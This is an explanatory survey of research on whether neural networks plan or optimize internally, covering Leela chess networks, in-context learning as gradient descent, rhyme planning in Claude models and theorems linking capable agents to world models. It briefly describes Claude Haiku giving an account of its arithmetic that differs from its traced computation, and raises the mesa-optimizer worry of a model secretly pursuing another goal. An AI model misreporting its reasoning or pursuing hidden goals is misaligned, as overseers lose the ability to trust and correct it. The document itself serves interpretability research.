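*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that the same network often finds a winning move but plays a different one. The researchers adapted a technique called the *logit lens*, which shows what move the network would choose after an intermediate layer if the later layers contributed nothing. In a tournament, the middle layers played at a rating of around 1,000, the next-to-last layer at 1,670 and the full network at 2,268. But in many puzzles an intermediate layer favoured the winning move and the full network did not, even when the move was an immediate checkmate. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*.

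Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the look-ahead had failed in these positions. Using the earlier study's selection criteria, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles to compare with 23,601 solved ones. They kept only forgotten puzzles where the network favoured the rest of the winning line once the first move had been played. Patching again showed that the third move's destination was unusually important. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, the single attention weight had more effect than the head's other 4,095 weights combined. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the network gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%, and removing the single weight reduced that to 1.0%.

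The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. The network did not have these estimates when it chose, because getting them requires running it again on each new position. Comparing them would amount to a very short search, which can improve play. In the puzzle tests by Ruoss and colleagues, a Leela network solved 88.6% when it chose moves directly and 95.9% when it chose them by comparing such estimates.

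The discarded moves are mostly aggressive. In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice, while the network chooses a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an old version of Stockfish to measure how each layer's preferred moves affected king safety and threats, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. They then *steered* the network by adding a pattern to its activity that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. Doing this just before the last layer recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

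Suppose, using invented numbers, that look-ahead adds 3 points to the score of a winning sacrifice and nothing to a quiet move, while a preference for safety subtracts 2.5 from the sacrifice and adds 1 to the quiet move. The quiet move wins, 1 to 0.5. If steering halves the preference, the sacrifice wins, 1.75 to 0.5, although the look-ahead has not changed.

The steering result is weaker evidence than it first appears. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, steering solved 519 more but lost 129 that the network had previously solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than bring back discarded answers. Puzzles tend to reward bold moves, so a bolder network would solve more of them even without recovering discarded answers. It is also unclear how many discarded answers came from look-ahead. Among forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and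 the winning move still led at the next-to-last layer, removing the single attention weight displaced that move in only 29.9%. In the rest, other heads may have carried the same information, or heuristics may have been enough.

A newer Leela network has a similar weakness, at least in one position that Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. White could give mate in one, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. One of the network's features detected a white pawn that helped defend White's position but had no part in the mate. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%.

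The network was failing at its training objective when it preferred safe moves in the forgotten puzzles. Leela's training teaches the network to match the full engine's search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its visits to the winning move. Such positions had probably never come up in training. A preference for safety seems to help in ordinary games, where the last layer adds about 600 rating points. Miłosz and colleagues found a related trade-off when they trained a newer network further on puzzles alone. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points.

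These puzzles show that a system can look ahead correctly and still act badly. The network's move depends on everything that contributes to the final score, and look-ahead is only one part of that. An observer who saw only the moves would therefore wrongly conclude that the network had missed the win, and knowing only about its look-ahead isn't enough to predict that it will play the winning move.

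### How far the look-ahead reaches

The original Leela study went no further than the third move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth. These signs weakened with distance and varied with the type of position. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as we would expect if it were comparing the two lines. But Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, which might also link a familiar sacrifice to the mate that usually follows it.

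Lin and colleagues broke the newer network's activity into simpler features and identified the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network apparently assesses candidate moves side by side, using largely separate computations. This could be part of a search, but the output stage calculates each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends, which would tend to produce this separation even if the scores came from heuristics rather than search.

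Nobody has shown that either network builds a tree of moves and replies as a chess engine does, and nobody has traced a complete planning algorithm through either network's weights. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduced the newer design, acknowledges that deeper analysis is needed to understand how the design's components support planning.

The newer network's results on forced mates show how quickly its ability declines as the mate gets further away. Miłosz and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the network chose a correct move at every turn, so longer mates also gave it more chances to fail. We can roughly separate these effects by assuming that, after a correct first move, the rest of the puzzle is as hard as an average puzzle one move shorter. For example, dividing the 58.0% solve rate for mates in five by the 77.2% rate for mates in four gives an accuracy of about 75% on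 the first move of a mate in five.

| Forced mate in | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The first move itself therefore seems to get harder to find as the mate gets further away. In 71% of the failures, the correct move was the network's second choice.

An actual search removes most of these errors. When Ruoss and colleagues let Leela run 400 simulations for each move, it solved 99.6% of their puzzles. With enough search, the engine also solved the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, but it needed more search when guided by the network's last layer than by the next-to-last layer.

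## Language models: learning from examples and planning ahead

Language models use the same type of network as the chess-playing models, but text has no legal moves or forced mates that researchers could use to check whether a model has looked ahead. A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers have claimed that two kinds of optimization happen inside the model. It may fit a smaller model to examples in the prompt, and it may plan what to write several words ahead.

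### Gradient descent inside a layer

If a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a language model will usually supply the French. This is called *in-context learning*. The model's parameters do not change, so anything it learns from the examples must be in its temporary activity. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that this activity carries out gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network.

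Suppose the prompt contains two examples, each an input x and an answer y: (1, 2) and (2, 4). The model has to predict the answer for x = 3. It could fit a line, y = w·x, by choosing w to make this error small:

½(w·1 − 2)² + ½(w·2 − 4)²

At w = 0, the slope of the error is −(1·2 + 2·4) = −10. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a step size from w. With a step size of 0.2, w becomes 2 and the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

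The same prediction can be calculated without w. Let the similarity between two inputs be their product, so that 3 has a similarity of 3 to the first input and 6 to the second. Then add up the answers, weighted by similarity, and multiply by the step size:

0.2 × (2·3 + 4·6) = 6

Attention layers work much like this, comparing the current token with earlier ones and collecting more information from those that match better. Von Oswald and colleagues showed how to set the weights of a simplified attention layer so that its output is exactly one step of gradient descent. Their layer leaves out *softmax*, an operation that normally turns the comparisons into positive numbers that add up to 1.

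The same computation can therefore be described in two ways. We can say that the layer improves a line by reducing its error, or that it evaluates a fixed formula that does not contain w or compare lines. The second description makes a single layer look like a heuristic, and the layer can fail like one. A step size of 0.2 is perfect when the example inputs are 1 and 2. But if the examples are (1, 2) and (3, 6), which lie on the same line, the formula predicts 12 for x = 3, although the second example gives the answer as 6.

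Several layers in a row make a better case for internal optimization. With a step size of 0.1, the first layer predicts 3. It also subtracts its predictions for the two examples from their answers, which leaves 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same formula to these remainders and adds 1.5 to the prediction, and the third adds 0.75, for a total of 5.25. Each layer corrects part of the error left by the one before, so the prediction approaches 6. This is an optimization algorithm, although it improves one estimate instead of choosing among several.

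Von Oswald and colleagues then trained single simplified layers on random problems of this kind. The trained layers' predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent, even for inputs on a different scale, and their weights matched the hand-built ones. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they had learned an additional correction. The researchers concluded that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers. But *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that a single layer of this kind can do no better on such problems than one step of gradient descent. Training had found the best formula available to the layer, so the result is little evidence about whether training favours optimizers when other solutions are possible.

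### What happens in real language models

These networks were trained only on regression problems, whereas language models learn mostly from ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the idea on a language model, LLaMA-7B, in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* The hand-built solution would need more than 99.99% of the entries in some of the model's weight matrices to be zero, and the actual matrices are far less sparse.

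The order of the examples also affects LLaMA's predictions. Swapping the two examples in the calculation above leaves the prediction at 6. Reordering the examples in LLaMA's prompt changed its predictions, and changed them more than when the researchers trained it on the examples with variants of gradient descent that can depend on order. Ordinary training on eight examples reached accuracies of only 36% to 49% on four datasets. It needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, comparable to what the model achieved with a few examples in its prompt.

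This is good evidence that examples in a prompt do not act like further training of the whole model, but weaker evidence against a small regression hidden in a few layers. Shen and colleagues tried training only selected parts of the model, but they could not test every part that might contain such a regression. The regression could also ignore the order of the examples while other parts of the model respond to it. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

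The examples may often teach the model nothing new. A model that already knows French only needs to recognize that the prompt calls for a translation. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave three language models and two simple classifiers the same examples. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, GPT-4o-mini scored 92% with one example, while the classifiers scored 68%. GPT-4o-mini still scored 92% with ten examples, so its accuracy evidently came from something other than the examples.

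When the examples closely resembled the case to be classified, the models usually agreed with the classifiers. The models agreed slightly more with the classifier that takes a vote among the nearest examples than with logistic regression, which Narnoli and Surdeanu used to represent gradient descent. This slightly favours describing in-context learning as a weighted sum of answers, but two systems can produce the same labels by different methods.

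Studies of models' internals also suggest that much in-context learning is recognition. Yin and Steinhardt compared two kinds of attention head in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). *Induction heads* find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it. *Function-vector heads* carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models depend mainly on function-vector heads when learning from a few examples.

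A model's training can also determine whether it recognizes a process it has seen before or learns the process from the prompt. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of random processes, each with its own probabilities of moving between ten states. When the collection was small, the network memorized it and used the prompt to identify the process. With a large collection, the network instead predicted the next state from what had followed the current state earlier in the prompt.

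The memorizing networks came to predict like an ideal observer who works out how likely each stored process is to have produced the sequence. But the circuit Gibson and colleagues traced summarizes the sequence and uses that summary to adjust how later layers respond. So the good fit to the ideal observer does not show that the network scores the stored processes one by one.

Attention can imitate other optimization methods too. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) proves that when each example in a prompt comes with a score, attention can combine the examples much as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm would, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. The paper also finds that attention weights in real language models correlate strongly with the scores, but a model that simply copied from the best examples would also show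 this correlation.

This doubt does not arise when designers build the optimizer in. *MesaNet* (2025) describes language models of up to a billion parameters with layers that solve a regression problem based on the text so far and can use more computation on harder cases. Training shapes the objective but does not have to discover the optimizer. These models are internal optimizers, but they optimize how well a layer fits the text it has just read. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about something very different, a model that pursues a goal in the world.

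### A rhyme chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

To find out, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of *features*, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then traced which features led to the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

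When they suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, it ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words in the middle of the line changed to fit. They could also make the line end in "green" by activating a feature for that word, but only if they did so at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. For example, the model added the line "And all the world is wet and green" to a poem about rain.

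The model therefore represents a word before writing it and uses that representation to build the line. But planning also requires evaluating the alternatives. The candidates "rabbit" and "habit" both came from features for the right rhyme, and the experiments do not show that the model evaluated the line each would lead to before favouring one. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers found the mechanism by which one route suppresses another.

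The successful injections even hint that the model does not evaluate its candidate words. The first line of the poem about rain ended in "fall", which does not rhyme with "green", yet the model wrote a sensible line leading up to "green". A planner that checked its candidates for rhyme might have rejected the word. However, the researchers had activated it artificially, perhaps too strongly for any check to overrule it.

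Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the features they extracted may not have included the planned words. More generally, their tracing method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the rhymes show that the model can plan ahead but not how often it does.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic reports that these sentences show the newer Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". Descriptions of activity are weaker evidence than an intervention, but they suggest that rhyme planning is not unique to Claude Haiku.

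### Planning and model size

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for *latent planning*, meaning planning that the model does not write down. The model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. The representation must also cause the model to write something earlier that prepares for that word. For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "The capital of Texas". This meets the first condition if it leads the model to write "Austin" later, but not the second if the model would have written "is" next without that representation.

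They tested this on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so a model needs to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". Performance improved with size, and the largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

Smaller models could fail even when they were able to work out the answer. In a similar task, they could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". They also had some features for the planned words. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activity of these features by five in cases where a model had failed, the model chose "an" much more often. Turning the features off in successful cases made performance worse. Neither change had much effect on "a", which is more common and seems to be the default.

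Part of the influence of the "accountant" feature on "an" must pass through intermediate features, such as those for choosing between "a" and "an". The feature could also promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together, but this can't explain the whole effect. When the researchers changed the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect was much weaker.

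In rhyming, by contrast, the largest model completed couplets with a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually retrieved the rhyming sound only near the end of the second line. When the researchers replaced this sound with another, the model produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. They then removed the last word of each new line to test whether the rest of the line had prepared for the new rhyme. When steered towards that rhyme, the model was no more likely to produce it after the new line than after the original one, so it had not written the rest of the line to fit the new rhyme.

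In a few cases the larger models did prepare for a particular word, but mostly within short phrases such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning abilities are piecemeal. Each model learns to plan where planning most improves its predictions, and it uses different circuits for different tasks. Choosing between "a" and "an" comes up far more often in ordinary text than writing couplets does.

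The usual training method may also do little to encourage planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own writing could encourage planning more. Their largest model is also small by current standards, and they found that planning was still improving with size.

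A chain of rules could satisfy their definition of planning without comparing alternatives. For example, financial records could suggest "accountant", and "accountant" calls for "an". This chain looks ahead by one word, but like the bacterium's rule that maltose follows lactose, it isn't a search. Latent planning therefore gives a model some of a planner's foresight without necessarily making it an internal optimizer.

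### Adding 36 and 59

A language model can do arithmetic by combining narrow rules. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the sum at around 92. Another detects that the numbers end in 6 and 9, and looks up the last digit of such sums, which is 5. Together they give 95. If the rough estimate allowed, say, anything from 88 to 97, then 95 would be the only possibility ending in 5.

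The researchers' tracing found the two parallel paths, but when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, and an observer might have expected the model to use it. The model's explanation probably came from what people write about addition, which it had learned separately from the ability to add.

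A narrow rule can still be useful in many contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model read a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The model was apparently calculating the publication year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began, which ended in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

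These results weaken the argument that a model that gets varied problems right must be running a general procedure. A collection of rules can cover many problems when the model can combine them and reuse them in new contexts. The results are not evidence against planning in poems, because a sum has only one correct answer and no options to choose between.

### Searching in writing

Besides the computation that happens inside it before it picks each token, a model can also reason in writing. Suppose a user asks which two of the numbers 17, 26 and 38 add up to 55. The model might write that 17 and 26 make 43, which is too small, then that 17 and 38 make 55, and answer 17 and 38.

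This is a search because the model writes out alternatives, tests each one against a criterion and keeps the one that meets it. That is true even if the model adds each pair using the rough estimates and lookups that Haiku uses. If we count the written text as part of the system, the system is an internal optimizer, even if no single run of the model compares alternatives. It arguably also meets Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, because the user's question explicitly states the objective.

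The written comparison has to affect the answer, though. A model could settle on 17 and 38 at once and then write out a comparison because that is what good answers look like. Haiku's explanation of its addition shows that models can describe a procedure they did not follow. To check, one could change the first attempt's written result from "43" to "55" and let the model continue. If it now stopped and chose 17 and 26, the written result would be guiding the search. If it still gave the correct answer, it might have worked out that answer separately or noticed the error.

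Writing also lets a model do longer calculations. In a standard transformer, each layer can use the results of earlier layers, including those at previous tokens, but it cannot send results back to an earlier one. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can do before it writes something. Once it has written a result, the first layer can use that result in the next run.

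Within this limit, models can do some reasoning without writing it down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a way to find words that a model is ready to output, whether or not it does. The method estimates how activity in each layer affects the chance of producing each word, now or later, averaged over many texts.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The copied sentence showed no sign of the calculation, but partway through the word "crookedly", the method detected "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. The last layers then shifted to the rest of "crookedly".

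These hidden words can affect what a model does. When Sonnet had thought of a sport but had not yet named it, the researchers replaced the activity for "soccer" with that for "rugby", and the model answered "rugby". When they suppressed this kind of activity altogether, the model could still write fluently but had difficulty with more complex reasoning that it did not write out.

A model may therefore consider alternatives without writing them down. Calculating 3² − 2 takes two steps in sequence and involves no choice between options, so it does not show this. A better test would give the model several options to compare while it copied a sentence, then alter its hidden estimate of one option's value and see whether its choice changed.

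## What theorems allow us to infer from good performance

To find out whether a network planned a route, a chess move or a rhyme, researchers had to look inside it. They could skip this step if someone proved that any system performing well enough on varied enough tasks must have a certain internal structure. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and researchers now call this the *agent structure problem*. An agent-like architecture is roughly a world model, a goal, and a search for actions that the model predicts will lead to the goal. The strongest theorems so far concern only the world model.

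### Ruling out the lookup table

A lookup table that lists the best action for every situation behaves exactly like a planner but contains no search. However, something had to find the right entries. If a table has to give the right one of two actions in each of 100 situations, the chance of filling it in correctly at random is about 1 in 10³⁰. A chess endgame table has the right entries because a computer compared the moves beforehand. When Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, he therefore allowed the architecture to lie anywhere in a system's history, including in whatever produced the table.

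This makes the claim more plausible but less useful. Bacteria, wasps and neural networks all have an outer optimizer in their history, and knowing that doesn't tell us what they will do when conditions change. To learn about the system itself, we need another way to rule out lookup tables, and the obvious one is size. If a system can receive 10 different observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 observations, and a table that uses the whole sequence needs an entry for each. At one byte per entry, it would be more than a million times the size of the partial eight-piece chess table.

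Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposed building a theorem on this growth. The idea is to imagine running every possible policy in a wide range of environments, keep only those that perform well and have short descriptions, and work out what structure they have. The length limit must exclude lookup tables but leave room for a real agent. Ideally, the theorem would give the minimum agent structure a model could contain, based on its number of parameters, running time and performance.

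The environments have to be varied because a short rule can cover many similar ones. In Altair's example, a policy that always follows the left wall gets through every maze that has no loops. Limiting description length rules out lookup tables but not heuristics like this one, which never compares two routes. Hubinger and colleagues expected training that favours short descriptions to produce a general maze procedure, but that procedure could be such a heuristic.

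Altair admitted that this was not yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "agent structure", had no definition. Some policies might also turn out to perform perfectly without agent structure, which Altair would find just as exciting. Dovetail, a research group that works on the question, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" on its page *Agent structure problem*. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* still presented it as a question in March 2026.

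A planner may not keep its world model separate from its planning. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (John Wentworth, 2022) discussed a version of the problem in which a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states should have a world model and a search process. Alex Flint, who proposed the behavioural definition of an optimizing system, replied with an agent that stores only a plan. It repeatedly samples some possible models of the world and adjusts the plan to do a little better in each, with larger adjustments for the models that fit its data best. Flint argued that the plan should end up as good as if the agent had first worked out what the world was like, even though its memory would contain no model that represented its overall beliefs. This agent optimizes, but a theorem that required a distinct, stored world model would be false of it. Flint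 thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient agents have to keep modelling and planning separate.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result in this area comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Conant and Ashby claimed to have shown that anyone designing a regulator must build a model of the system it regulates, and that a brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently.

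In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing its *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that in some state a regulator's response sometimes leads to outcome 1 and sometimes to outcome 2, and that outcome 1 is more common overall. If the regulator always gave the first response in that state, outcome 1 would become even more common and the outcome would be more predictable. The best regulators therefore never mix responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Where several responses lead to the same outcome, a regulator can drop all but one without doing any worse. The simplest of the best regulators thus gives one fixed response to each state.

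The theorem defines "model" so weakly that a regulator could give the same response in every state and still qualify, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. By this standard, a bottle cap is a model of the water in the bottle, because it does the same thing whatever the water does. Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex.

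Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that in the proof the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. Wentworth then gives three conditions under which a regulator must store a model. First, it receives information in two stages and must choose what to remember from the first before learning its task in the second. Second, it makes optimal decisions while remembering as little as possible. Third, the possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different beliefs about the system, at least one task requires different behaviour.

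For example, someone might look at the sky in the morning and judge the chance of rain to be 10%, 40% or 80%. If they only have to decide whether to take an umbrella, which is worth taking above 30%, they just need to remember whether the chance was above 30%. If they might have to decide either that or whether to cancel a picnic, which is worthwhile above 60%, they need to remember which of the three figures it was. With enough possible decisions, the regulator's memory has to be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system, given what the regulator has seen.

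It is fair to call a memory like this a "model", but the person could still act on it by following two rules, one for umbrellas and one for picnics, without comparing alternatives. Real systems also seldom make optimal decisions with the smallest possible memory. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) relaxes other assumptions of the original theorem, so that the regulator can have imperfect information and the outcome can depend partly on chance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) instead treats the regulator and the world as two computer programs that exchange data.

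Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved in 2004 that if a controller removes more entropy from a system than any controller without information about the system could, its actions must carry at least as many bits of information about the system's initial state as the extra bits of entropy it removes. For example, if a controller without information could remove at most 2 bits and another controller removes 5, the second controller's actions carry at least 3 bits of information. The theorem applies even if the controller is not optimal. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) illustrates it with two ways of blocking out noise. Earplugs work without any information about the incoming sound, whereas noise-cancelling headphones detect the sound and play its inverse. Having information does not guarantee that a controller removes extra entropy, because it can waste the information.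 Even headphones that use their information well only transform a sound wave, without considering alternatives.

### A world model in an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues proved something closer to what people had wanted from the good regulator theorem. Their world has a finite number of states, its laws do not change, and an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can see which state it is in. It receives a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences, and the *depth* of the goal is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − d times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine the probability P of any transition, such as a particular action leading from one state to another, to within

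√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))]

If P is 0.5, d is 0.1 and n is 51, this is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105.

| Goal depth n | Failure rate d | True probability P | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.316 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.021 |

We can learn as much about the world from an agent that is only a tenth as successful as it could be at very deep goals as from a reliable agent with shallower goals. In the last row, the error can be twice the probability itself, so an agent could treat a rare event as impossible and still meet the condition.

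The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time, and that the door always closes again. The agent has to push it 10 times, and its first action commits it to one of two results: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of coming true, so an optimal agent chooses that. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. An observer who sees the switch can infer from the agent's choices alone that the probability that a push opens the door is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes narrow this range, but an imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which widens it.

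To test this, the researchers generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on varying amounts of experience. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the average error in the world model recovered from their choices shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the goal depth. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average.

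The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover the transition probabilities, even partially, from an optimal *myopic* agent, which only handles goals that it must achieve with its next action. For example, if such an agent has to light a lamp by pressing one of two buttons, it presses the first whether the chances of success are 90% and 20% or 50% and 40%, because it only needs to know which button is better. Goals that involve counting repeated attempts reveal more because the best choice depends on how large a probability is.

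Mastering a single goal is not enough either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that a policy optimal for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about the world, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model of such a world could involve 1,900 independent probabilities. The rest of the information has to come from how the agent's choices change with its goal.

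### Having a model without planning

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become general without learning a world model, even if its training is model-free. But they say their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Similarly, a reader could reconstruct much of a railway map from a poster listing the fastest route between every pair of stations, even though the poster does no planning.

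A lookup table can meet the proof's conditions. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, and 50 either-or goals for each transition make 100,000 goals. A table could store the right first choice for each goal, along with directions from every state to every other. The paper's method would recover an accurate world model from this table, although nobody would say that the table plans.

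The number of goals in the full set grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical table could hold a separate answer for each. An agent that could handle them all would have to compute its answers. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect very general agents to do more than look up stored responses, but none of these theorems shows that the computation has to compare alternatives.

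The method can also miss a world model. An agent might model its world accurately but plan badly, and so fail at too many goals to meet the theorem's condition. Richens and colleagues note that researchers might still find the model by probing the agent's internal activity. We could likewise infer little from the theorem about a chess network that found a winning line and then rejected it.

### Randomness, hidden states and memory

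The original theorem applies only to agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, as long as d is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options of every either-or goal would have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the world. The guarantee is weaker for agents that may randomize. With P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and goals of depth 51, the largest possible error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

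Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work for agents that do not randomize. Under these goals, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If P is 0.2, a single success has a 20% chance, seven failures in a row have a 21% chance, and eight have a 17% chance. An optimal agent therefore chooses seven failures over one success, and one success over eight failures. From these two choices, we can infer that P is between about 0.19 and 0.20.

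Cifuentes proved that the theorem still holds when the agent can't fully observe the world, even if every state looks the same to it. Only the agent's first choice takes knowledge. After that, it can wander at random, because it will eventually make the required attempts by accident and nothing penalizes it for being slow. It may even achieve the goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slowness were penalized, and that it does fail when every state looks the same and goals refer only to what the agent can observe. The result is therefore weak evidence about how agents cope with hidden states in practice.

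*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a more natural account of hidden states and requires agents to do well only on average. The agents bet on whether an event will follow a given series of actions, and their *regret* is how far their success rate falls short of the best possible rate, as a fraction of that best rate. If an event has a 90% chance, an agent with a regret of 5% can make the wrong bet at most 5.6% of the time. If the event has a 55% chance, the same regret allows wrong bets up to 27.5% of the time. Low regret therefore forces an agent to get clear cases right but constrains it much less in close ones. To recover an actual probability, one has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and vary those odds until it switches.

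The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a sign at the entrance to a maze indicates which way to turn at a later junction, and is right 90% of the time. The junction looks the same whichever way the sign points. If the sign points each way equally often, an agent that forgets it will be right only 50% of the time, which is a regret of 44% relative to the best achievable 90%. Any agent with much lower regret must have remembered something that distinguishes the two cases.

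Nayebi stresses that no such theorem can show that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. An agent would not need to remember the sign in a maze where the prize is always on the left. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly proves that agents that do well at tasks involving a limited set of actions encode a partial world model covering those actions. Good performance is therefore evidence of knowledge about whatever the tasks tested, and how much we can infer from a high score depends on how varied those tasks were.

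### Which goal?

In all these results about goals and bets, the researchers know what the agent is supposed to achieve. Hubinger and colleagues worried about the case where nobody knows the goal. If an agent fails at the goals it receives because it is pursuing something else, it does not meet the conditions of the theorems, so we can infer nothing about it from them.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to work out a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every policy is optimal if the reward is the same whatever happens. A robot that earns 1 point per minute regardless of what it does maximizes its reward whether it drives north, drives in circles or stands still. So at least one reward function always makes the observed behaviour optimal, and usually many do, as with the objectives that fit the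 toy cell's fluxes. Richens and colleagues note that determining the reward function completely requires knowing the optimal policy in several environments.

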